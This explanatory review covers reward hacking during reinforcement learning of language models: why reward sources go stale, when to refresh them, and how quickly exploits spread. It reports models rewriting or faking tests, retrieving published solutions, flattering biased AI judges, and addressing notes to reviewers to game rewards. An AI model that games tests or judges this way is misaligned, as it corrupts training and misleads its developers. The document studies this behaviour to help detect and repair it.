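# Scheduled and triggered refresh of reward sources when reward hacking starts suddenly

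## Reward sources, how they go stale, and what it means to refresh them

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at tasks. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, to make it better at tasks such as writing code, solving mathematics problems and answering questions helpfully. The model being trained is called the policy, each attempt at a task is a rollout, and whatever scores the rollout is the reward source. Sometimes the policy finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Developers therefore need to refresh the reward source, either at fixed intervals or when something shows that the policy is exploiting it.

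In each training step, the policy produces a batch of rollouts, the reward source scores each one, and an update to the policy's parameters makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a common variant, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy attempts the same task several times and the update favours the attempts that beat the group's average. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used 16 attempts at each of 16 coding tasks per step. Even this small experiment produced 40,960 rollouts over 160 steps. That is too many for people to read closely, so the scoring has to be automatic, and the update does not account for how an attempt earned its score.

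### Three kinds of reward source

Developers rely on people to judge qualities that no program can check, such as helpfulness. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) states the usual assumption that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability $\sigma(R(a)-R(b))$, where $R$ is an answer's score and $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. An answer that scores two points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. Developers then train the policy to raise $R$, which measures approval rather than quality. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes a robot hand that was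 supposed to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

An AI judge is a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. It is cheaper than a panel of raters, but it has its own biases. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced a bias by adding a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer praised itself. The policy eventually learned to praise its own answers, and its total score kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell.

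A programmatic verifier is code, usually a test suite, that runs the policy's answer and returns a pass or a fail. In one setup in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), the prompt referred to a function that would test the policy's program but did not include the function's code. The policy could therefore write its own test function that passed anything, and the environment would run that function and give full reward.

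The proxy reward is the score that the policy trains on. A gold reward is a better measure of what the developer wants, and developers use it only to check the policy, not to train it. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) withheld the true reward in this way in *Countdown-Code*, and Ackermann and colleagues describe experiments in which a large reward model stands in for the human raters. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that when a verifier accepts wrong answers, average reward can rise while correctness falls. The proxy curve alone can therefore look like progress. Outside such experiments, developers rarely have a full gold reward, and if they had one that was cheap enough, they would train on it.

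### Why a fixed source goes stale

Ackermann and colleagues explain most clearly how reward models go stale. The reward model is trained on people's comparisons of answers from an earlier model, $\pi^1$. Each update then moves the policy further from $\pi^1$, toward answers the reward model has never had to score. The reward model that fits best on $\pi^1$'s answers is typically also the best fit for the current policy's answers only at the first training step. If the reward model is too simple to reproduce human judgment exactly, even unlimited comparisons of $\pi^1$'s answers do not close this gap. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which slows the drift but also limits useful learning.

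This effect has been known since at least 2017, when *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al.) reported an experiment that gathered human feedback only at the start of training. In Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long volleys. The paper concluded that feedback has to continue during training.

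AI judges and verifiers go stale somewhat differently. With a test suite, the checks people did on it become outdated, even though its code stays the same throughout training and was not learned from an earlier model's answers. Lu and colleagues tried hardening 256 coding environments (an environment is a task together with its workspace and scoring code) before training began. When they worked on one environment at a time and probed with the untrained policy, they fixed only nine, and hacks made up 37.2% of rollouts over the run, compared with 36.9% with no protection. When they copied the early fixes to similar environments, they covered 192 of the 256 and hacking fell to 0.05%. But two of the eight families of flaw remained unfixed, because the untrained policy gave no sign of them.

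*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports something similar in the coding environments of Alibaba's Qwen Team. The team had already closed several obvious leaks, for instance by deleting each repository's later history, which might contain the fix. After that, rollouts that tampered with the tests passed 47% of the time, below the 60% average. Rollouts that searched for and retrieved a published solution passed 72% of the time. These are correlations, and a policy may well tamper more when a task is hard. Still, one would expect this pattern if the repairs had stopped the older exploits from earning reward and left a newer one open. The team concludes that no fixed reward function stays effective as the policy grows more capable. That is a broad claim to base on four kinds of coding reward, though nothing in the work on reward models contradicts it.

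Some bad reward sources, however, are wrong from the start rather than stale. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets in OpenAI's audit, that reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures than to answers to the same problem that did not. The policy could exploit this flaw without first drifting toward unusual outputs.

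### What a refresh involves

A refresh renews the reward source, and the work depends on the kind of source.

To refresh a reward model, developers sample new pairs of answers from the current policy, have people compare them, and retrain. Casper and colleagues note that RLHF in practice already runs as a loop like this. The labels are the main expense. Ackermann and colleagues avoid collecting new ones by reusing the old comparisons and giving more weight to those the current policy would be more likely to produce. This needs only computation, but retraining after every policy update would take too much, so they retrain at intervals. Reweighting does little about a hack that doesn't appear in the old comparisons.

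Fresh labels have weaknesses too. Raters who see the same flat images will approve the same misplaced robot hand. The current policy also generates the data that trains the next reward model, so each shapes the other. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) analyses this feedback loop as a game.

To refresh an AI judge, developers rewrite its rubric or prompt, or add a check. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, added a check after an agent in training learned to stuff its actions with strings of increasingly complicated code. The strings overwhelmed the judge, which passed work it should have failed. A single check on style, not specific to any task, stopped the hack. Making such an edit takes less effort than confirming that the new judge still grades ordinary answers properly. *Gaia2* tests its verifier on sequences of actions known to be correct,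 and on altered copies whose right verdict is also known.

To refresh a programmatic verifier, somebody repairs the code and re-tests it. Lu and colleagues gave this job to another language model and accepted a repair only if it passed three gates:

- The task description and the existing test assertions are intact.
- The exploit that prompted the repair now fails.
- A reference solution, and earlier solutions that raised no suspicion, still pass.

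Without the last gate, a repair that failed everything would count as a success. In one version of the experiment, 82 patches took only 0.86 GPU-hours. Repairs in production training take much more work. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze all changes to its production environments for roughly a month in April 2026. It flagged over 10% of the environments for problems ranging from reward hacks to ordinary breakage, and returned each to use only after fixing it. People had to judge the flagged environments, and before the freeze, faults had been arriving faster than staff could handle them.

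### Two meanings of "threshold"

People who write about sudden reward hacking often speak of a threshold, and they can mean either of two things.

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which models start to hack, or start to hack much more. Researchers look for one by comparing stronger and weaker models, but the evidence is mixed. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a report by the coding company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. It also cites a benchmark called SpecBench, on which more capable models hacked less.

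A training-step threshold is a point within a single run. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned several models on data that contained some hacks, then trained them by reinforcement learning. Models that began with a hack rate (the share of rollouts that exploit a flaw) near zero were exploiting the proxy within 100 steps. Llama 3.1 8B never did, though it is about the same size as some of the others.

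A capability threshold, if one exists, would help a developer decide which models to watch closely, but not when to refresh a reward source. To time a refresh, a developer needs the onset, the first training step at which the hack rate reaches a stated level. Deng and colleagues define it as $t_\tau=\min\{t: H_t\ge\tau\}$, where $H_t$ is the hack rate at step $t$, and set $\tau$ at 50%. Lu and colleagues require the ten-step average hack rate to reach 20% and then stay at 10% or more for another twenty steps.

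The measured onset of reward hacking can depend heavily on the choice of thresholds, so a reported onset means little without them. Wang, Hao and colleagues applied twelve combinations of thresholds to each of their runs. The earliest and latest onsets were 14 steps apart when the judge favoured self-praise in an instruction-following task, but ranged from step 301 to step 443 when it favoured a particular answer format.

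### From onset to resumption

Here is an invented run, with the onset threshold at 20%.

| Training step | Event |
|---|---|
| 40 | The exploit first appears, in about 1 rollout in 200 |
| 60 to 80 | Take-off: the hack rate climbs from 5% to 70% |
| 70 | Onset: the hack rate passes 20% |
| 85 | Alarm: a measurement or a reviewer flags the exploit, and training pauses |
| Paused at 85 | Repair: developers fix the reward source and test the fix |
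| 85, or earlier | Resumption: training continues from step 85, or from a copy of the policy saved before step 40 |

The detection delay, from onset to alarm, is 15 steps. The exposure, the number of steps during which the policy earns reward for hacking, is 45 because the exploit earned reward for a while before it became common. If training had continued during a 20-step repair, the exposure would have been 65. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy, and a rollback is a return to a checkpoint from before the hack. Resuming from step 85 instead keeps everything the policy has learned, including the hack.

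In practice, an alarm is of limited use until someone knows what to repair. In February 2026 Anthropic saw its Mythos Preview model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward for honesty. The company rolled back three days of training, changed the environments and resumed. OpenAI's goblin problem took far longer to diagnose. Staff measured the rise in goblin references in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, but found the cause only months later, when GPT-5.5 was already in training.

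If the developers of the invented run had ignored alarms and refreshed every 100 steps, the refresh at step 100 would have ended the exposure after 60 steps, not much later than the alarm did. Had the exploit first appeared at step 105, the exposure would have lasted 95 steps. Refreshing every 50 steps might not have ended the exposure sooner, because only about 1 rollout in 200 shows the exploit at step 50, and a sample of 100 rollouts would miss it about 60% of the time. A triggered refresh, which waits for an alarm, avoids unnecessary repairs but leaves the policy exposed indefinitely if the alarm never sounds.

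Whether to refresh on a schedule or when an alarm fires depends largely on how fast hacking spreads once it starts. If it needs thousands of steps to spread, a weekly refresh may well catch it in time. If it needs twenty, as in the table, a scheduled refresh will catch it in time only by luck, and even a good alarm leaves little time to respond.

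## How suddenly hacking begins: the evidence and its limits

When a program does the scoring, hacking can go from rare to dominant within a few dozen training steps. It usually develops more slowly when policies train against a reward model, and with AI judges it has been both sudden and gradual. In many runs, hacking never starts. Nearly all of the evidence comes from small models, and from flaws that researchers planted or left open to observe the hacking.

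### Where the claim comes from

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, did much to establish the idea that hacking arrives abruptly. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each flawed in a known way, for four simulated environments: highway traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of different abilities on the proxies and kept the true reward for checking. They mostly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000. As a check, they also varied the length of training, how finely the agent could control its actions and how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

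Larger networks earned a lower true reward on five of the nine proxies. The drop was sharp on four of those five, three of which came from the traffic simulator. In one, the true goal was a short commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge a car from the on-ramp by slightly slowing the traffic around it. Larger ones raised the average speed by stopping the car on the ramp, so that nobody on the highway had to brake. Pan and colleagues called such shifts phase transitions and warned that extrapolating from smaller networks would not predict them.

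These drops are weak evidence for timing a refresh, though. Each point on the curves is a separate, fully trained agent, and the drop lies between one network size and the next, so it is what the previous section called a capability threshold, not a training-step threshold. Pan and colleagues varied the length of training only in Riverraid. There the true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then fell, but they do not count this among the phase transitions. The proxy penalized jerky movement too little, a flaw that seems to have done no harm when they varied the network size instead.

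Later results conflict even on how capability affects hacking. Rogero adds to the conflicting findings in the previous section with results from ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that models can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on it, but Claude models were an exception.

### Coding environments

Most of the evidence about when hacking starts within a run comes from coding tasks, because in those tasks researchers can often check exactly whether a rollout cheated. *Countdown-Code* uses an arithmetic puzzle in which the policy must combine a list of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The policy can edit both the file for its answer and the file containing the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that any answer passes.

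Of eight off-the-shelf models trained on this puzzle by reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B). The other six got better at arithmetic, even though the loophole was open and using it would have earned just as much reward.

The results were different when the researchers began by fine-tuning the other models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that passed by cheating. These models started to exploit the proxy within 100 steps, but the hack rate took a few hundred steps to approach 100% in the worst-affected models. It climbed more slowly in the Qwen3 models and never passed 20% in some smaller models. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning data of one of the worst-affected models, its hack rate stayed near zero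 for the whole run.

So the fast climb depended on a habit the policy already had. The concentration of bad examples also mattered. In a second experiment on three small models, with the fine-tuning set fixed at 2,000 solutions, hacking began later when 5% were cheats than when 10% or 20% were. The 5% set contained only 100 cheats, fewer than in the main experiment, but they made up a larger share of the data. One small model whose hacking rate had stayed under 20% in the main experiment reached about 80% in the second.

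*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a quicker course, in which hacking receded before it took hold. Two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, trained on programming problems with tests that they could rewrite. For about ten steps they tried to rewrite the tests and failed. These attempts earned no reward, so the models went back to solving the problems honestly, and a developer who checked at step 20 would have seen hacking decline. From about step 25, the models hacked successfully by replacing the test logic with print statements that could not fail, and this behavior dominated the rest of training. Both models went through the same phases in all five repeats.

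A much larger set of runs suggests that onset is less predictable than five matching repeats might imply. Deng and colleagues recorded 325 runs and repeated some recipes ten times, with the same starting model, the same data in the same order and the same settings. They then tested how well five of those runs predicted the other five. Across eight recipes, the median onset of one half differed from that of the other by 24% on average, and by 45% for the worst recipe. One recipe, with less than half the usual learning rate, had an error of exactly zero, most likely because none of its runs reached the 50% threshold. The rule records the final step as the onset for such runs.

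The timing of onset also varies a great deal with the training recipe. Deng and colleagues used a simulator to choose four orderings of the same training problems, and these delayed onset by 97% on average compared with four simpler orderings. A starting model that hacked more often did not always reach the threshold sooner. A developer who has timed onset in one run therefore knows rather little about when it will occur in the next.

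#### Production runs and attempts to reproduce them

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's paper and the best-known study of production environments, showed that models which learn to hack real training environments can go on to misbehave in unrelated settings. The models learned about the available hacks beforehand, from the prompt or from synthetic documents, so the study is better evidence about what happens after a model learns about an exploit than about how long a model takes to find one.

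Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. When the prompt described the hacks and asked the model not to use them, all four models learned to hack under most settings. In one run, the model learned to hack and later stopped. When the models learned about the hacks only from about 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

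EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* provides the most direct counter-evidence. EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable verifier and put hints about each exploit in the problem descriptions. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one example run, the gap between the exploitable verifier and a secure one grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Many of the apparent hacks were honest attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

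EleutherAI suspected that the model family was the cause and switched to GPT-OSS, which had learned to hack much more readily after fine-tuning on examples. But GPT-OSS failed to hack from documents alone in Golechha and colleagues' replication, while Qwen3 hacked in most of Deng and colleagues' recipes. Whether hacking becomes common seems to depend on the combination of model, exploit and prior exposure, and nobody has yet worked out which combinations are safe.

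There is even less evidence for large training runs. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. Here too, the Qwen Team closed the obvious leaks in its software repositories before training. Late in training, the policy began reconnecting the repositories to GitHub or downloading their history by other means. The team then blocked any command that combined a repository link with a network tool, and found by manual inspection that the hacking had effectively stopped.

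The Qwen report plots a benchmark score against training steps, with and without this block. The score counts copied solutions as well as genuine ones, so the plot can't show when hacking began. The report does support the claim that a new exploit can appear late in training. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) comes closer to measuring a hack rate. It tracks a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model during training by counting phrases such as "git log --all", a command that lists a repository's whole history. But this count includes attempts that found nothing, and probably some innocent uses of the command.

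### Reward models decline smoothly

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard evidence for gradual change. Measuring overoptimization with human raters would have taken too many labels, so the researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those pairs. They then trained a policy against each proxy while tracking the policy's score from the 6-billion-parameter model, called the gold reward.

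They measured how far the policy had moved by $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$. The term under the root is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the policy $\pi$ gives every answer the same probability as the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{init}}$ and grows as the two diverge. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d),$$

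where $R$ is the gain over the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on things such as the size of the proxy reward model and how much data it had. The gold reward rises, reaches a peak and then declines, while the proxy reward goes on rising.

The formula implies a gentle decline after the peak, which lies at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. At $x$ times that distance, the gain is $x(1-\ln x)$ times its peak value. In these runs the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If the gold reward peaks at step 1,000, it still has 89% of its peak gain at step 1,500 and 61% at step 2,000, and it returns to its starting value at about step 2,700. A refresh 500 steps late would therefore lose little of the gain, whereas in some of the coding runs above, hacking would already have taken over completely.

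The result has held up reasonably well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold reward, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats the 2022 study as its closest empirical precedent.

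This evidence has two limitations. The gold reward was itself a reward model, from the same family of language models as the proxies, so a weakness they all shared would not have shown up as a decline. The curve is also an average over many kinds of request, so it would barely move if the policy abruptly learned a trick that worked on 3% of prompts.

Gao and colleagues also found that policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peak at almost the same distance from their starting points. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' finding that larger networks hack more, although Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.

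### AI judges with known biases

Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of reward source can produce both sudden and gradual hacking. They used CHERRL, a testbed in which they planted biases in an AI judge. One judge scores each answer against the rubric, and a second adds a bonus if the answer shows the habit that the planted bias favors. The researchers record the first judge's score separately so they can see when the total reward diverges from it.

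Each run had one of four planted biases: a preference for certain words (lexical), blessing phrases (tone), self-praise, or a particular layout (format). Each bias was planted in two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions. The policy was always Qwen3-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters.

Their onset rule has two conditions, both measured as averages over five steps. The average gap between the total score and the first judge's score must reach a threshold of 0.08, 0.10 or 0.12, and the habit must appear in at least 15%, 20%, 25% or 30% of the top-scoring answers. With a bonus of 0.5, those gaps correspond to the second judge finding the habit in 16% to 24% of all answers. The rule is applied with each of the twelve threshold combinations. The most frequent onset becomes the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

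| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range across thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68 to 79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91 to 95 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115 to 161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301 to 443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460 to 466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478 to 492 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | No hacking | |
| HealthBench | Format | No hacking | |

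Reward hacking can start late and still develop quickly. On HealthBench, the policy went 460 steps without exploiting the bonus for self-praise, then passed all twelve combinations of thresholds within six steps. After 450 clean steps, a developer could reasonably have concluded that hacking was unlikely.

The speed of the climb varied just as much. In the lexical run on HealthBench, the habit went from 20% to 60% of answers in 18 steps. In the format run on VerInstruct, going from 20% to only 30% took 140 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how difficult each habit was for the model. When they asked the model for each habit directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and the other three at least 95% of the time. The size of the bonus made almost no difference to the format run, where the climb took about 140 steps with a bonus of either 0.3 or 1.0. In the lexical run, the habit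 reached 20% of answers at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 80 with a bonus of 1.0.

The researchers found that hacking started sooner when the habit already tended to accompany good answers. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were only about half as high in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and self-praise had the two latest onsets. The link is plausible, but it rests on six runs across two datasets. The researchers measured the association over the first 60 steps, and the earliest onset came at step 68, so the measurement may include some early hacking.

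Neither of the two runs without hacking shows that the judge was safe. Wang and colleagues suspect that the habit was too rare in these runs for the policy to discover in the time available, in which case a longer run might have led to hacking.

### How much of the suddenness is measurement?

A steady process can look sudden on a chart of percentages. Suppose the hack rate $p$ starts at 0.1% and its log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, rise by 0.1 at every step. The log-odds follow a straight line, but the hack rate takes 30 steps to reach 2% and then climbs to 25% at step 58, 50% at step 69 and 90% at step 91.

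Raising the threshold from 2% to 50% moves the onset of hacking in this run from step 30 to step 69. An alarm at step 75 would have a detection delay of 45 steps with the 2% threshold and 6 steps with the 50% threshold. Comparing detectors from different studies is therefore risky unless the thresholds match.

A low threshold can also be crossed by chance, because batches are small. If the hack rate holds steady at 1% and each step has 256 rollouts, about one batch in twenty will show more than 2%, and a rule that takes the first crossing as the onset will probably fire within 20 steps. This is a good reason to average over several steps, as Wang and colleagues do, or to require the rate to stay above the threshold.

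Other rules set a relative threshold instead of a fixed percentage. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) treats a model as hacking once hacks outnumber correct answers, or once correctness falls below half that of the starting model. On problems that the policy solves 10% of the time, a hack rate of 11% is enough. On easy problems, hacks must first replace many correct answers, so the same growth in hacking would count as starting later.

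#### What counts as a hack

Researchers also disagree about which rollouts to count as hacks. *Countdown-Code* defines a hack as a rollout that passes the test without solving the puzzle. Deng and colleagues also count failed attempts to rig the test, and correct programs that come with a rigged test. In the Phi and Llama runs, hacking began in the first ten steps if attempts are counted, but after step 25 if only successes are.

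The format run in CHERRL shows the same thing with a single set of data. The habit reached 20% at step 171, but the reference onset is step 301 because the rule also requires a gap in the scores. Someone could fairly report either step as the start of hacking.

#### What averages hide

An average over tasks can hide early hacking. If one task in ten has a broken test and the policy exploits it every time, the overall hack rate is 10%, below a 25% threshold for onset, even though the rate on those tasks is already 100%. Breaking the rate down by task family would reveal this, if the developer knows which tasks belong together.

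Averaging over runs has the opposite effect and makes sudden changes look gradual. If ten runs each go from no hacking to complete hacking within five steps, but at different points between steps 100 and 300, their average rises gradually over those 200 steps. Smoothing a single run's curve has the same effect on a smaller scale. The curves in *Countdown-Code* are rolling averages, so some of the climbs may have been steeper than they look.

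#### How far the argument goes

The general form of this objection comes from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities come from the choice of metric. Suppose a task requires getting ten digits right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time succeeds on 11% of tasks, and one that gets each right 95% of the time succeeds on 60%. Steady improvement on individual digits can therefore look like a sudden jump when only fully correct answers count.

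This objection applies only partly to Pan and colleagues. Their true rewards were mostly quantities such as commute time, which have no pass mark. The larger networks also behaved visibly differently, stopping the car on the ramp instead of merging, and smooth improvement at one behaviour does not explain that change. A stronger objection is probably that they tested a limited number of network sizes, since a drop between two neighbouring sizes might look less sharp with more sizes in between.

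The argument is right that the plotting scale affects how sudden a rise in the hack rate looks within a training run, but changing the scale doesn't give the developer more time to respond. An exam score measures a skill indirectly, whereas the hack rate is the share of rollouts that exploit the flaw, and those rollouts shape the next update however they are plotted. In the example above, the rate still goes from 10% to 90% in 44 steps.

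If the log-odds of hacking rose in a straight line, a developer could measure hacking rates of 0.5% and 1% a few steps apart and work out when the rate would reach 50%. This advance warning would be very useful, even if hacking took off quickly.

The runs give mixed support for this hope. Deng and colleagues' simulator uses log-odds, and its predictions of median onset were off by 11% on average, compared with 24% for predictions from five real runs. But it needs earlier runs in the same environment with the same exploit, and it can't predict an exploit that none of those runs contained. In the Phi and Llama runs, a line through the first 20 steps would have sloped down, and in the *Countdown-Code* models that never cheated, there was presumably no trend to extrapolate.

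### The missing evidence on human raters

No study in this literature has used human ratings throughout a run to trace a sudden start of hacking. Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that others had often seen overoptimization against human preferences but had not measured it carefully because labels were too expensive. Wang and colleagues still call dense human feedback over a whole run infeasible. To check their unbiased judge, two of them scored answers from 24 training steps across different runs. The judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is decent support for the judge, but 24 scattered steps can't show how suddenly hacking begins within a run.

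Estimating a hack rate near 50% to within five percentage points takes about 400 ratings. Repeating the estimate every ten steps for 500 steps takes about 20,000 ratings for a single run, and the onset varies too much between runs for one run to be enough.

The coding results also may not carry over to human raters. A test suite accepts the same trick every time, while a person may notice a repeated compliment and start marking it down, which could slow or stop a sudden rise in hacking. But raters who can't see the trick, like those who watched the robot hand, would keep rewarding it. The published evidence doesn't show which is more common in practice.

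| Reward source | Observed shape | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Programmatic verifier, small experiments | Often fast, with hacking taking over in tens to hundreds of steps; sometimes slow, absent or reversed | Fairly good, but mostly small models and known flaws; EleutherAI found little hacking |
| Programmatic verifier, large runs | New exploits late in training; speed of take-off unclear | Thin: benchmark scores and keyword counts in place of hack rates |
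| AI judge | Both: 20% to 60% in 18 steps for one bias, 20% to 30% in 140 steps for another; no hacking in two of eight settings | Moderate: one testbed, one small policy, planted biases |
| Reward model, with a larger model in place of people | Smooth rise and slow decline of the gold reward | Good for averages; could miss abrupt tricks on a few prompts |
| Reward model trained on people's ratings | Decline seen often, shape not carefully measured | Thin: repeated human checks cost too much |
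| Live human raters throughout training | Unknown | Almost none |

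## Why a rare exploit takes over quickly

A policy cannot learn an exploit it never tries, so hacking begins with discovery, when a rollout happens to use the exploit and earns reward for it. The update then makes the exploit slightly more likely, so the next batch contains slightly more of it and the next update reinforces it more strongly. Discovery can take a long and unpredictable time, but this amplification may need only tens of steps.

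### Discovery

Suppose the policy uses an exploit in a share $p$ of its rollouts, and each training step has $B$ rollouts. The chance that a step contains the exploit at least once is

$$1-(1-p)^B.$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and 256 rollouts per step, as in *From Rebound to Remedy*, the chance that the exploit appears at least once is 23% in a single step and 92% within ten steps. A person who read 100 of the policy's answers before training would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

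If the policy uses the exploit once in 100,000 rollouts, the chance that it appears falls to 0.26% per step, or about 40% over a 200-step run. At one in ten million, the chance over the whole run is about 0.5%. EleutherAI suggests that comparing the hack rate with the number of rollouts in a run could serve as a safety check, since hacking is very unlikely when the rate is tiny relative to that number. Such rates are hard to measure, though, because many different strings can express the same hack. More rollouts per prompt make discovery more likely, and Deng and colleagues found that they can make hacking start earlier.

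The formula assumes the exploit is equally likely on every task, which is rarely true in practice. Suppose the policy uses the exploit 10% of the time on one task in a hundred and never on the others. The overall rate is still 0.1%, but if each step includes 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, only 12% of steps contain the exploit. When the exploit does appear on a task, it appears in about two of the 16 attempts on average.

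### Amplification

A simple model of what happens next is

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=s\,p(1-p),$$

where $t$ counts training steps and $s$ is the strength of selection, which grows with the learning rate and with the extra reward that the exploit earns. Growth is slow at first because few rollouts contain the exploit, and slow at the end because little other behavior remains to displace. The log-odds of hacking rise by $s$ at every step, as in the straight-line example of the previous section.

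With $s=0.1$, the hack rate takes about 23 steps to go from 0.1% to 1% and another 46 to reach 50%. The full climb from 1% to 99% takes 92 steps. These figures illustrate the model and do not predict any particular run, but the value of $s$ is realistic. In one of the runs by Wang and colleagues, the hack rate rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps, which works out to $s=0.1$ per step. Their slow format run works out to about 0.004, and at that rate the climb from 1% to 50% would take about 1,200 steps.

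#### Real updates wait longer and rise more sharply

This is the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) consider a policy that chooses among fixed behaviors with adjustable weights. They recover the replicator equation only if training uses the natural gradient, an idealized update that measures step size by how much the policy's probabilities change. The ordinary gradient measures step size by how much the parameters change, and it produces similar dynamics, except that rare behaviors change more slowly.

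*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) explains the delay. Under the ordinary gradient, each action's score grows at a rate proportional to the action's probability, so a rare action becomes more likely only slowly, however good it is. In the paper's three-action example, the best action started at 1%, and the policy needed more than 7,000 iterations to escape from a worse one.

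*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the growth rate for a policy with two kinds of answer, one rewarded and one not. The rate is proportional to $[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$ under GRPO, the group-based method described earlier, and to $[p(1-p)]^2$ under a policy gradient that does not rescale rewards within the group. The table compares the rules with each one's speed set so that an exploit goes from 0.1% to 50% in 69 steps.

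| Update rule | Growth proportional to | Reaches 1% at | Climb from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | $p(1-p)$ | step 23 | 44 steps |
| GRPO, idealized | $[p(1-p)]^{1.5}$ | step 48 | 12 steps |
| Plain policy gradient | $[p(1-p)]^2$ | step 62 | 2 steps |

A real run is unlikely to switch to the exploit in two steps, because training methods usually limit how much a single update can change the model. The order of the rows matters more than the numbers. Under the rules closest to real training, the exploit stays below 1% for more of the run and then climbs faster.

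#### What GRPO does with a lone success

GRPO takes an attempt's reward $R$, subtracts the group's average reward $\mu$, and divides the difference by $\sigma$, the standard deviation within the group. The result is called the attempt's advantage. If one attempt in 16 passes, $\mu=1/16$ and $\sigma=\sqrt{15}/16\approx0.24$, so the success gets an advantage of $\sqrt{15}\approx3.9$ and each failure gets about −0.26. If half the attempts pass, each success gets an advantage of only 1.

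Rare successes get this extra weight mostly because the advantage is divided by $\sigma$. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), removing the division shrinks a lone success's advantage nearly threefold in groups of 8, and up to about tenfold in groups of 64 to 128. A variant called Dr. GRPO omits the division.

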